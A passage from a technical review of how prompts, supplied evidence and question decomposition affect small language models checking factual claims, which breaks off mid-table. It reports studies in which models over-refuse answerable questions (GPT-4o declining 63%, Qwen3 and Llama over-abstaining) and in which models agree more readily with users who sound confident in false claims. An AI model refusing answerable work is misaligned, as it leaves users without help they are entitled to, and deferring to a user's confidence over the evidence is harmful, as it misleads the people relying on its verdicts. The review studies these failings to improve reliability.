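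Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had language models generate roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then used GPT-4.1 nano to check claims from a sample of the articles against Wikipedia and selected websites. The checking prompt allows "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, the verdict must be "insufficient". The prompt's three worked examples include a claim that a school was founded in 1920. Evidence that the school was founded in 1850 refutes the claim, while evidence that mentions only its location and art programs is insufficient.

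Suppose a user checks the claim that a village school opened in 1962, which is true. The search finds the school's address and a report on its sports day, but no opening date. The table shows the result each rule would give in this case and in two variants where the user claims 1972 instead.

| Claim and evidence | Rule in ClaimCheck | Rule in LLMpedia |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 (true), no date found | "Refuted", a wrong verdict | "Insufficient", which is correct about the evidence but leaves a true claim unconfirmed |
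| 1972 (false), no date found | "Refuted", which is correct but has no evidence behind it | "Insufficient", so a false claim goes unflagged |
| 1972 (false), a page gives 1962 | "Refuted" | "Refuted" |

The first row assumes that Qwen3 4B applies the "refuted" rule. But ClaimCheck's label definitions overlap, since a claim for which the search finds nothing relevant also lacks a credible source. A small model has to resolve that contradiction itself.

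Whether silence is a good reason to call a claim false depends on how many of the claims are false and how reliably the search finds support for true ones. Putta and colleagues tested ClaimCheck on 500 AVeriTeC claims, of which 61.0% were refuted and 24.4% supported. Leaving out the other two labels, about 29% of the claims were true. Suppose that the search finds apparent support for 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones (both figures are invented). When it finds none, the probability that the claim is false is

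(0.71 × 0.95) / (0.71 × 0.95 + 0.29 × 0.20) ≈ 92%.

If instead half the claims are true and the search finds support for only 30% of the true ones, the probability drops to 58%. ClaimCheck's rule is therefore reasonable for widely discussed claims that fact-checkers already suspect, but poor for claims about local or obscure facts.

ClaimCheck got 76.4% of the 500 claims right, slightly more than GPT-4o with web search (74.6%). This doesn't show that the rule helps, because Putta and colleagues never ran the system without it. The test also hardly penalizes the rule, since only 7% of the claims were labeled "not enough evidence". Other systems do badly on that label too, and none in a recent AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on it or on "conflicting evidence", according to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026).

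Counting claims as refuted when the evidence doesn't mention them would have distorted the results of LLMpedia. For articles by GPT-5 mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of claims, refuted 1.2% and was insufficient for 30.5%. Under that rule, the share of claims labelled false could have risen to about 32%.

Even with the rule and the examples, GPT-4.1 nano sometimes answered "refuted" when the evidence did not address the claim. Saeed and Razniewski therefore added a program that changes "refuted" to "insufficient" when the explanation contains a phrase such as "does not mention". It changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts. A person who reviewed 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia agreed with 31 of 33 "insufficient" verdicts but only 27 of 33 "refuted" ones.

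Neither rule helps a model understand the evidence better, but LLMpedia's rule separates claims the evidence contradicts from claims it doesn't address. A user who finds a lack of evidence suspicious can still treat "insufficient" as a warning. ClaimCheck's rule gives both cases the same label, so the user has to read the explanation to tell them apart.

Definitions can also be too strict. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a "Tribunal" procedure in which a program enforced a rule that a comparison of figures over a period counted only if the claim stated that period. One claim put tourism at 24% of Kenya's GDP, and the evidence gave 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. The 9B and 27B Qwen models and Gemma 4 31B all answered "refuted" when they read the passages directly, but every version of the Tribunal abstained because the claim named no period. In a table of results, this abstention looks the same as one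 caused by a model's uncertainty.

Even a careful label definition may not match the answer key. Putta and colleagues point to two AVeriTeC claims from October 2020. "Joe Biden wants to ban fracking" is labelled "refuted", while the claim that he said he wants to ban it is labelled "conflicting evidence". They estimate that such inconsistencies limit any system to about 80% accuracy on AVeriTeC.

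### Short prompts and short answers

Putta and colleagues adapted their prompts from DEFAME, a system built around the much larger GPT-4o. They simplified the instructions and cut words because long prompts more easily exceed what a small model can process. They did not compare the long and short versions, but they did see Qwen3 4B lose track of its task. It was supposed to summarize each article in at most five sentences, and it often repeated large parts of the text instead. When the prompt grew long, the model tended to summarize the whole prompt. (The shortening was not thorough. One prompt still tells the model to compare an image with its caption, although ClaimCheck checks only text.)

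A role line such as "You are a careful fact-checker" is an obvious candidate for cutting. Qazi and colleagues, Saeed and Razniewski, and Pavlíček and colleagues all used one, but none of them tested it separately, so their results provide no evidence that it improves discrimination or the threshold.

Asking a model for a short answer is riskier than giving it a short prompt. The company Giskard tested requests for short answers in Phare, a benchmark of 17 leading models. *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), published on Giskard's website, reports that instructions such as "answer this question briefly" lowered most models' resistance to hallucination by up to 20%. The full paper, *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), reports that 11 of the 17 models were significantly affected.

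Many questions in this test contained a false premise, such as a claim from a satirical news site. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. Dora suggests that models accept the premise when they must be brief because a good rebuttal takes more words than an invented answer.

That explanation applies less to verification questions, because "false" is as short as "true". Phare tested leading models, not small ones specifically. When a model is asked for a verdict, the main risk of a brevity instruction is probably that the model skips the reasoning it would otherwise have written first.

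Le Jeune and colleagues also varied how sure the user sounded. When the user expressed confidence in a false claim, ten of the 17 models were significantly worse at rejecting it, by up to 15%. This looks like a lower threshold for agreement, which a user can avoid by stating the claim without an opinion.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Qwen3 4B has a "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it replies. Putta and colleagues switched this mode on and off for 100 claims.

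| Thinking mode | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| On at every step | 75% |
| Off only when choosing the verdict | 65% |
| Off only when summarizing articles | 66% |
| On only when choosing the verdict | 61% |
| Off at every step | 54% |

A gap of 21 points is large even for a sample of 100 claims, but the smaller differences between single steps could be noise. Without thinking, the system was less accurate than always answering "refuted" would be on the full set of 500 claims (61%). With thinking, its accuracy was well above 61%, so the gain probably comes from telling the labels apart better and not just from more "refuted" verdicts, though Putta and colleagues do not report results by label. Thinking added only about 5 seconds per claim on a data-center graphics card. On a consumer card, ClaimCheck took 79 seconds per claim with thinking on.

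Models sometimes answer "Unknown" even when their reasoning reaches the correct label. Ling and colleagues used a separate program to identify the conclusions that models reached before answering "Unknown". In 40.6% of these cases, the conclusion matched the correct label. This percentage is rough because the program was unreliable.

Asking a model to check its own reasoning seems to do harm. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics, science and questions that combine several facts. In one prompt, Advani told the model to verify each step before proceeding, and in another, to review its reasoning for flaws after solving the problem. Larger models then graded every step of the reasoning from 0 to 1.

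The reflective prompts lowered the average grade in 78% of the comparisons. Advani reports effects from d = −0.14 to d = −0.33, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the grades follow a bell curve, the average solution with a reflective prompt ranks below about 63% of ordinary solutions at −0.33 and below about 56% at −0.14, compared with 50% if the prompt had no effect. Averaged over all models and tasks, the effect was −0.14 for reviewing and −0.15 for verifying.

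Advani calls the cause "pseudo-reflection", meaning that a small model cannot really examine its reasoning, so it writes text that resembles an examination and introduces new errors. Advani's evidence is that hallucinations rose from 25% of errors to 27% or 28%, while calculation errors fell from 60% to 56%. The explanation may be right, but these figures don't support it, because they are shares of all errors and a fall in one share must raise others. The same shift was also larger when the researcher supplied the correct context, which improved the reasoning.

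The study also measured the quality of the reasoning, not the accuracy of the final answers, and it included no fact-checking verdicts. Its main text gives a temperature of zero (no randomness in choosing words), but its supplement gives 0.7 to 1.0. The evidence against reflective prompts is therefore modest, but nothing here suggests that they help small models.

The results for Qwen3 4B and for reflective prompts are compatible, because Qwen3's developers trained it to reason before answering, while older models may never have learned the skill needed to follow a line such as "review your reasoning". Advani also found flawed reasoning in 50% to 69% of correct answers, depending on the model. Written reasons may improve a verdict, but users should not treat them as proof that it is correct.

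### Output format

A program can use a model's verdict only if it can find it in the reply. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, a fixed search pattern failed to extract an answer from 22% of replies by the 3B Llama 3 model, 2.6% by the 8B and 0.9% by the 70B. The failure rate also varied by model family, at 94% for EuroLLM 1.7B and 2.3% for Gemma 3 1B.

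The failures were also more common on harder tests. For the 8B Llama model, the failure rate was 0.3% on easy science questions and 25% on GPQA, a set of very difficult ones. Excluding unreadable replies may therefore remove many of the hardest questions and overstate the model's accuracy.

Often a reply is unusable because of the program that reads it. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a strict JSON reader could use only 3 of 20 replies from Llama 3.1 8B, while a more tolerant one could use all 20. The model had wrapped the JSON in other formatting, answered in ordinary sentences or run out of space before finishing. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025) found a similar problem with medical notes, where the program had failed to locate the structured part in about 20% of the unreadable replies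 from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 2.4% of those from 14B models.

Some software offers a JSON mode, which steers the model toward tokens that keep the output valid. *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* (2026) reports that this reduces but does not eliminate malformed output, because models still insert conversational openings or reasoning into the fields.

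Output in a valid format can still be wrong. *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026) tested Qwen 3.5 0.8B on converting orders into structured data. With JSON, 81.6% of the results were correct and only 0.3% failed to parse, but 14.9% parsed and were wrong. With formats that failed to parse more often, at least some of the errors were visible.

The answer format mainly changes coverage, for reasons unrelated to whether the model knows the answer. Unusable replies can be a small problem with recent models of about 9 billion parameters. When Pavlíček and colleagues allowed one retry, only four of the 300 replies from Qwen 3.5 9B remained unusable.

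### A prompt before and after

The two prompts below are illustrations for a small model that checks a claim against a supplied passage. The first combines several common instructions:

> You are a world-class fact-checker. I'm fairly sure this claim is right, but please check it against the passage. Be brief. Answer only if you are absolutely certain. If nothing supports the claim, it is false. Review your reasoning for flaws. Reply only in JSON, with the label "true", "false" or "unknown".

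The second could read:

> Check the claim using only the passage.
>
> SUPPORTED: the passage establishes every part of the claim.
> REFUTED: the passage states something that cannot be true if the claim is true.
> NOT ENOUGH INFORMATION: the passage does neither.
>
> Example claim: The school opened in 1962.
> "The school opened in 1958." REFUTED
> "The school opened in 1962." SUPPORTED
> "The school has 60 pupils." NOT ENOUGH INFORMATION
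>
> First compare the claim with the passage in two or three sentences. Then write one of the three labels alone on the last line.

| Change | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| No role | None of the studies that used a role line tested its effect. |
| No opinion about the claim | Le Jeune and colleagues found that confident users got fewer corrections from 10 of 17 models. |
| A defined third label instead of "absolutely certain" | Small models gave more verdicts, not fewer, under the certainty instruction of Qazi and colleagues. |
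| Silence no longer means "false" | Saeed and Razniewski used this rule with worked examples, though some confusion remained. |
| Reasoning first, and no request for brevity | Thinking raised accuracy from 54% to 75% for Putta and colleagues. Dora reports more hallucination with brief answers. |
| No review of the reasoning | Advani found slightly worse reasoning with such instructions in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. |
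| Label on the last line instead of JSON | A strict JSON reader rejected 17 of 20 replies in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*. |

A model may apply the definition of SUPPORTED too strictly. In Pavlíček and colleagues' test, Qwen 3.5 27B applied a similar definition so literally that it declined more than half of the supported claims, while the 9B version was less strict. Asking for two or three sentences of reasoning may help less than a trained thinking mode, which the user should switch on if the model has one.

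The evidence in the table comes from different models and tasks, and no study has tested this combination of changes. Before adopting the second prompt, a user could test both prompts on the same few dozen passages, balanced across the three labels.

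## What supplied evidence changes

A prompt can tell a model how to judge a claim, but only a document can supply a fact the model lacks. Documents also change the task from recalling whether the claim is true to finding the relevant passage, comparing it with the claim, and noticing when nothing in the text settles the matter. Each step can fail in two directions. The invented examples below concern the claim that a bridge opened in 1931.

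| Step | Ends in a hallucination | Ends in a false abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Find the passage | The model takes a date from a sentence about another bridge and answers "refuted". | The model overlooks the sentence with the opening date and answers "not enough information". |
| Compare it with the claim | Work began in 1931 and the bridge opened in 1934, but the model sees "1931" and answers "supported". | The passage has "opened to traffic in 1931", and the model declines because the claim has only "opened". |
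| Notice whether anything settles the matter | No document gives a date, and the model answers from memory. | The bridge opened a year after the station, which opened in 1930, but the model declines because no sentence states the date. |

### Judging whether the evidence is sufficient

When a model given documents gets a claim wrong, the fault may lie with the model or with the search that found the documents. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated the two by first checking whether the documents were sufficient, meaning that they supported some plausible answer to the question. A judge can decide this without knowing the correct answer, and a sufficient text can still be wrong. For a verification question, the plausible answers are yes and no, so a text is sufficient if it supports or refutes the claim.

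The definition is strict about inference. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Many people would answer "France" from the first sentence alone, so the number of abstentions a study counts as false depends partly on how strict the definition is.

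Joren and colleagues labeled large datasets using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large commercial model, with instructions and one worked example. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases, compared with 81% for a method that checked whether the text contained the known correct answer. The table shows how three models, all larger than the small models this report covers, answered the same 115 questions.

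| Model | Sufficient context: correct / abstained / wrong | Insufficient context: correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% / 2% / 14% | 10% / 50% / 40% |
| GPT-4o | 83% / 5% / 13% | 23% / 62% / 15% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71% / 3% / 25% | 10% / 56% / 35% |

Joren and colleagues concluded that large models answer well when the context is sufficient but often answer wrongly when it is not, while smaller models (Gemma 2 27B and Mistral 7B) often hallucinate or abstain even with sufficient context. The table for Mistral 7B doesn't separate the two kinds of context, but it allows a rough check. On MuSiQue, where 55% of the questions had insufficient context, the model answered 59% of all questions wrongly and declined 12%. Even if it answered wrongly or declined every time the context was insufficient, it also did so on at least 35% of the questions with sufficient context.

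Documents can also make a model less likely to abstain. Mistral 7B declined 30% of the MuSiQue questions without documents and 12% with them. On HotpotQA, another set of questions that combine facts, the rate rose slightly with documents, from 8% to 9%. A model can also be right without sufficient evidence, because it remembers the answer or guesses. Joren and colleagues list yes-or-no questions as one reason this happens, so a test that scores only verdicts will miss many unsupported ones unless "not enough information" is the correct label for some of its claims.

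To remedy this, the researchers combined a sufficiency label with the model's own confidence and had the system abstain when the combined score was low. For Gemma 2 27B, this improved selective accuracy by more than 10% on HotpotQA at the most cautious settings but did not improve it on MuSiQue. The labeling model had 24 billion parameters, which makes the method unattractive to someone whose main model has 8 billion.

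Later studies report more mixed results for small models. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports that smaller open models such as Llama 3.1 8B tend to abstain too often when the documents contain the answer. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested that model along with Phi-4-mini (3.8B) and Qwen 2.5 7B. With the relevant passages removed and an instruction to abstain, they answered at most 3% of the questions. Qwen 3.5 9B abstained less reliably when Pavlíček and colleagues withheld the annotators' evidence, giving a verdict on 43 of 300 claims.

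Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, is much more pessimistic and infers that models the size of Qwen 2.5 7B mostly fail to use what a search finds. For each of 756 questions, Pandey gave the model a passage containing the correct answer. It correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it could not answer from memory, and it got wrong 42% of those it could. Of its failures, 24% were refusals and 61% were responses with no meaningful overlap with the passage.

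The passages may be the problem. They came from a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia, yet 76% of the questions had a passage containing the answer. Most of these matches are probably coincidences. If the answer is "London", a passage that mentions London counts as a match even if it has nothing to do with the question. If so, many of the refusals were correct abstentions, and the study mainly measured the effect of irrelevant text. Pandey also required an exact match with the reference answer, and a looser rule raises the 14.6% to about 21%. Setiawan used passages that annotators had linked to each question, and the three small models matched the reference answer exactly on 57% of the questions they answered.

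### Three small models and the same five sentences

The scientific claim study by Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues comes closest to everyday fact-checking with a local model. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B judged 2,035 claims, each with the five most relevant sentences from its source document. A fourth program, a version of DeBERTa, is an entailment model, trained only to judge whether one text supports another, contradicts it, or does neither. The middle columns show the share of claims with each label that the model judged correctly. The last two columns are approximate figures calculated from the published rates.

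| Model | Support (858 claims) | Contradict (152) | Not Enough Evidence (1,025) | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 80% | 96% | 36% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 39% | 93% | 40% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 27% | 80% | 52% | 71% |
| DeBERTa | 68% | 89% | 5% | 97% | 36% |

A perfect model would have a coverage of 50%. Qwen3 and Llama were too cautious. Qwen3 answered "Not Enough Evidence" for 34% of supported claims, and Llama did so for 24% of supported claims and 40% of contradicted ones. Mistral had the opposite problem, labelling 179 claims "Support" when the evidence was insufficient, compared with 35 for Qwen3. It also labelled 57 of the 152 contradicted claims "Support", more than the roughly 41 it got right.

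Overall accuracy doesn't reflect these differences, since Qwen3 and Llama both scored 81%. Qwen3 is clearly the better choice for someone who mainly wants to catch false claims, because it found twice as many as Llama and labelled only two as supported.

Supplying evidence also seems to remove a strong bias toward one verdict. When Kim and colleagues had Qwen3 8B judge references from memory, it called 95% of the genuine ones fabricated. Here, with evidence supplied, it wrongly answered "Contradict" for only about 2% of the claims that the evidence did not contradict. The two tasks differ in many ways, but a model that can compare a claim with a text has less need to default to one verdict.

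DeBERTa's poor result is weak evidence about entailment models in general. The model scored each of the five sentences separately, and a formula then combined the scores but ignored the probability that a sentence was neutral. For one claim with insufficient evidence, 97% of the weighted probability was neutral. Of the remaining 3%, 55% favored support, so the formula returned "Support" because the threshold was 52%. The researchers had chosen the formula and threshold using only claims that were supported or contradicted, so the tuning did not reward abstention. On the part of the benchmark without insufficient-evidence claims, DeBERTa scored 74%, and the three language models scored between 70% and 78%.

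The researchers combined the two kinds of model in the hope of reducing errors. Their rule kept a verdict if both models agreed and otherwise answered "Not Enough Evidence". For Qwen3, this corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overturned 133 correct ones. Coverage fell from 36% to 28%, while selective accuracy rose only from about 90% to 92%. A second checker helps little if it is much worse than the first and any disagreement counts as an abstention.

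In the benchmark behind all these comparisons, every contradicted claim comes from SciFact, a collection of claims about research papers, and every claim with insufficient evidence comes from CliniFact, a collection about clinical trials. A model may therefore seem good at recognizing insufficient evidence when it is actually responding to the style of the clinical claims.

### Flawed and misleading evidence

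Evidence can also be ambiguous or contradict itself. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, took questions with passages that answered them and had language models introduce one of six flaws:

- an ambiguity
- a contradiction
- missing information
- a false premise in the question
- the wrong level of detail
- a request for an opinion that facts cannot settle

The model had to either answer the question or reply with a code for the flaw. Mild versions of each flaw left the question answerable, so the test also detects excessive caution.

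One example begins with a question about when the East India Company took control of India. The altered question asks only about "the company", and the altered passage also mentions the Dutch East India Company. (The original is not flawless either. The passage says that the company gained a foothold in 1611, which is not the same as taking control.)

Small models did badly. The Qwen 1.5 models gave the correct refusal code on fewer than 17% of the flawed questions at every size, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their accuracy on answerable questions rose from 13% at 4 billion parameters to 56% at 7 billion, without a matching improvement in refusal. Llama 3.1 70B scored about three times as high on refusal as the 8B model, but slightly lower on answering.

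These scores understate how often a model declines, because a refusal with the wrong code counts as a failure. When the passage had the wrong level of detail, nine large models answered only 6% of the questions. They chose the correct refusal code for 8% and wrongly reported missing information for 82%. That mistake is minor for a user who wants to know whether to trust a verdict. Muhamed and colleagues don't give this breakdown for the small models.

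The large models also showed the usual trade-off. GPT-4o answered only 4% of the flawed questions but refused 63% of the answerable ones, while o4-mini, another OpenAI model, answered 22% and refused 18%.

A false passage that reads well causes a different problem, because a small model may repeat its error. Setiawan took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with a plausible wrong one, such as another person's name, then put each altered passage among four irrelevant ones. Setiawan told the three small models to abstain if the context was insufficient, but they answered 41.6% of these questions. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason step by step about whether the context was sufficient changed little.

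Setiawan counts every answer as a failure, which is harsh because the prompt told the models to use only the context, and the context contained an answer. The context was even sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. In fact-checking, a model in this position that answers "supported" has judged the passage correctly but endorsed a false claim, and no instruction about insufficient evidence will prevent that.

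The model's memory can serve as a partial check on the supplied passages. Setiawan had each model answer a second time without any passages, and abstain if it was confident and the two answers conflicted. This reduced answers to misleading questions from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers. The rule cannot distinguish a false passage from a true one that corrects the model's memory, and such corrections are often the reason for supplying documents.

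### Amount, relevance, order and form

More text helps only if it adds something relevant. When Joren and colleagues lengthened the context from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, the share of questions with sufficient context rose modestly, and going to 10,000 tokens added almost nothing. Extra text can also do harm. Given sufficient context, Gemma 2 27B nearly matched Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA (64% against 68%), where it read five short passages. It fell far behind on MuSiQue (23% against 83%), which supplies 20 passages. Joren and colleagues attribute Gemma's better result on HotpotQA to the shorter context. Harder questions probably don't explain the difference, since Gemini did better on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA.

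Large models have a related difficulty when given several documents. In the single-passage version of *RefusalBench*, the nine large models answered 12% of the questions that had missing information, compared with 57% in a version with ten passages. The questions in the two versions differ, so the number of passages may not be the only cause. But a model may be more likely to find something that looks like an answer when it has more text to search.

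Irrelevant passages do less damage if the right one is easy to find. In Setiawan's supportive condition, all five places held relevant passages, repeated where necessary. Replacing two of the five with irrelevant ones lowered the share of exact matches only from 57% to 55%. This is an easy test, because three places still contained relevant text.

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* shows most clearly how well small models pick out the right document. The researchers collected articles by PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, and had GPT-3.5 summarize them. Each model judged 6,137 political claims on PolitiFact's six-point scale, first from memory and then with the three, six or nine summaries closest to the claim. The table gives macro-F1 scores. The last two models are large and are included for comparison.

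| Model | No summaries | 3 summaries | 6 summaries | 9 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The gains are large, but every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict on the claim it covered. The matching summary was among the first three for 96% of the claims, so the model usually had only to recognize it and copy the label. The test therefore measures how well a model finds and uses an existing fact-check rather than how well it weighs evidence. Larger models were much better at this narrower task. With three summaries, Llama 3.2 3B got only 43% of the claims right, compared with 64% for the 11B model and 80% for the 90B model. Adding more summaries did no harm and slightly helped the two small models.

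The models abstained on about 10% of the claims, but the search had missed the matching article for only about 3%, so at least two-thirds of the abstentions were false.

In *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025) let Llama 3 8B and three other models search Google or Wikipedia, and supplied the results as short snippets, full pages or summaries written by the model itself. They report in the results section that search improved accuracy and that summaries worked significantly better than the other two forms, but they state in the abstract and conclusion that outside information brought no significant improvement. The comparison also favored search, because they plotted the best result from the three forms of evidence for each source against a single test without evidence. Summaries are a reasonable choice for a small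 model, but this study is weak support for them.

Its figures on unusable replies are more informative. With a typical prompt that contained a full fact-checking article and asked for a verdict on the claim, 39% of Llama 3 8B's replies had no usable score, compared with 7% for Llama 3 70B. Fontana and colleagues noticed that smaller models in particular failed to follow the required format after a long text, and reported that repeating the format at the end of the prompt helped significantly. The reminder adds only a few words, so it is worth including whenever the prompt contains long documents.

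Another option is to work out the answer beforehand and state it in the prompt, so that the model only has to report it, not extract it from a passage. *Noēsis* (2026) describes a system that does this, with which a 2-billion-parameter model reached "factual parity", presumably with larger models. The approach suits dates, prices and other facts that a database can hold, but it is less useful for claims that nobody has looked up before. For those, supplying separate evidence for each part of the claim is another way to keep the passages short and relevant.

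The order of the supplied passages has the least evidence behind it. Pandey cites earlier work in which models had trouble using information from the middle of a long context, and suggests that small models may favor whatever comes first, but did not test this. Pavlíček and colleagues found that a majority vote over five passage orders did better than a single reading. Some verdicts must therefore have changed between readings, but the result does not show which position is best. Putting the most relevant passage first is a sensible default, and a verdict that changes when the passages are reordered is worth checking.

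## Answering sub-questions one at a time

A small model may have every fact a question depends on and still answer it wrongly, because it has to find and combine the facts in one step. Question decomposition splits the question into smaller ones that the model answers separately. The method works without documents, so it suits closed-book questions, but it doesn't supply facts the model lacks.

### One question, three ways

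*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?" Answering it requires listing the founding members, naming their capitals and picking the northernmost one. The paper compares three ways of asking a model multi-step questions like this one.

| Method | What the model receives |
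|---|---|
| Direct | The whole question, with an instruction to reply with only the answer |
| One prompt | All the sub-questions in order, with an instruction to answer each in turn |
| Separate calls | The first sub-question alone, then the second with the first answer filled in, and so on. A last call combines the answers. |

With separate calls, the model sees neither the original question nor the earlier steps while it works on a sub-question.

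The six founding members are Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. Germany has the northernmost capital, since Berlin is slightly further north than Amsterdam. If a model answers "Denmark" directly, the user can't see where it went wrong. With sub-questions, the user can see that the model listed Denmark, which joined in 1973, as a founder. But the final answer is still wrong, even if the model gets every capital and latitude right, because the later steps rely on the wrong list.

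Checking a claim, such as "the Netherlands has the northernmost capital of the six countries", takes one more step. A program or another model call compares the claim with the final answer.

### Knowing two facts but not their combination

A model can answer each step of a question correctly and still get the whole question wrong. Researchers call the share of questions where this happens the compositionality gap, and *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirms that it persists in newer models, including Llama 3 3B.

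*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in three large open models with written reasoning switched off. A typical question was "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" The researchers kept only questions where the model knew both facts separately. From memory, the models still got only 37% to 64% of the combined questions right. When the prompt stated the facts, they got 100%, even with invented names and 16 irrelevant chains of facts.

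*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) takes one explanation from earlier work, which is that the model often retrieves the linking fact (here, Steven Spielberg) but its later layers do not use it. Asking for the director first puts the name into the text, so the second step becomes an ordinary lookup.

Small models may need to answer sub-questions one at a time even when the prompt contains all the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models read three people's birth years, then read that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The models had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. None reliably beat random guessing, even with 8 billion parameters.

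On some questions, the gap nearly vanishes if the model can write out its reasoning. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models of 3 to 141 billion parameters on Bamboogle, a set of 125 two-step factual questions, and let them reason step by step. The models got each step right 69% of the time, both steps right 53% of the time, and the whole question right 52% of the time. Over 80% of their failures on the whole question involved a step they could not answer on its own. Decomposition can therefore help more when the model would otherwise answer immediately than when it already reasons before replying.

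### Chain-of-Verification

Sub-questions can also test an answer that the model has already given. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model check its own work in four steps:

1. Draft an answer.
2. Write questions that test the facts in the draft.
3. Answer those questions.
4. Revise the draft in light of the answers.

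"Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models" gives an example in which a model names Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg among politicians born in New York. When asked where each was born, the model correctly answers Chicago and Boston, and then removes both names.

The researchers varied how much the model could see during the third step. They used Llama 65B, which is much larger than the small models this report covers and had no instruction tuning. The table shows the share of correct names in lists like the one above, and the share of facts in short biographies that an automatic checker found support for.

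| Version | Names correct | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 56% |
| Questions and answers in one prompt, with the draft in view | 29% | 61% |
| Answers in one call, without the draft | 36% | not run |
| Each answer in its own call, without the draft | 32% | 64% |
| As above, plus an explicit comparison with the draft | not run | 71% |

The lists improved partly because they became shorter. In the best version, the number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. The biographies lost a much smaller share of their correct facts. Their average length fell from 16.6 facts to 12.3, with correct facts falling from about 9.3 to 8.8 and wrong ones by about half.

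Hiding the draft helps because a model bases each new word on everything in its context, including its own mistakes. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that, across seven open models, more than 75% of wrong answers on a multiple-choice test repeated a mistake already in the conversation. If the conversation contained one of three possible wrong answers, about a third would repeat it by chance.

Telling a model to be critical does not fully replace hiding the error from it. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), a wrong draft generally kept influencing models on an arithmetic puzzle even after they had identified it as wrong, although one model family largely recovered. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that prompting models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. Showing Gemma 3 12B fewer of its earlier turns did improve its results on a long task.

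Hiding the draft can't correct a mistake that the model would make without seeing it. If the model learned the wrong birthplace for Bloomberg in training, it will probably give that birthplace in a separate call too.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also report that Llama 65B answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly, although only 17% of the names in its drafts were right. This comparison slightly overstates the method's benefit, because thinking of politicians who were born in a given city is harder than recalling where a named politician was born. There is less to gain when a model is asked to verify a claim, because the user has already supplied the name.

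### Yes-or-no or open sub-questions

A sub-question can be a yes-or-no question that includes the fact to be checked ("Was Bloomberg born in New York?") or an open question that asks for it ("Where was Bloomberg born?"). Dhuliawala and colleagues compared the two forms on a harder set of list questions. When the model answered each sub-question in its own call, 22% of the names in the final lists were correct with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. With either form, 15% were correct when the model could see the draft.

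With about two names per list and 55 lists, the difference between 19% and 22% is three or four names, which is weak evidence on its own. The researchers' ChatGPT examples show the danger more clearly. Asked when Fumio Kishida was born, ChatGPT answered 29 July 1957, but it also agreed that he was born on 27 July. It agreed that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, then said in the same reply that he was born in a Washington hospital.

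A model can't answer an open question by automatically agreeing or disagreeing, so open questions avoid the verdict bias that affects many small models. However, Davidson and colleagues found that small models are worse at recalling a fact than at checking it, so a model might fail an open sub-question about a claim it could have judged. A reasonable compromise is to ask the open question first and compare the answer with the claim, treating "I don't know" as a gap in memory rather than evidence against the claim.

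### Nine models and 1,433 questions

Madhwal and colleagues ran the fullest comparison of the three methods. They gave nine models 1,433 questions from six collections, without documents. They had removed questions that were ambiguous or flawed, or whose answers were likely to change. A large model wrote the sub-questions, and the researchers checked every set by hand so that bad sub-questions could not explain a wrong answer.

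The table shows accuracy for the three small models. Each cell gives the results for the direct question, for one prompt with all the sub-questions, and for a separate call for each sub-question.

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
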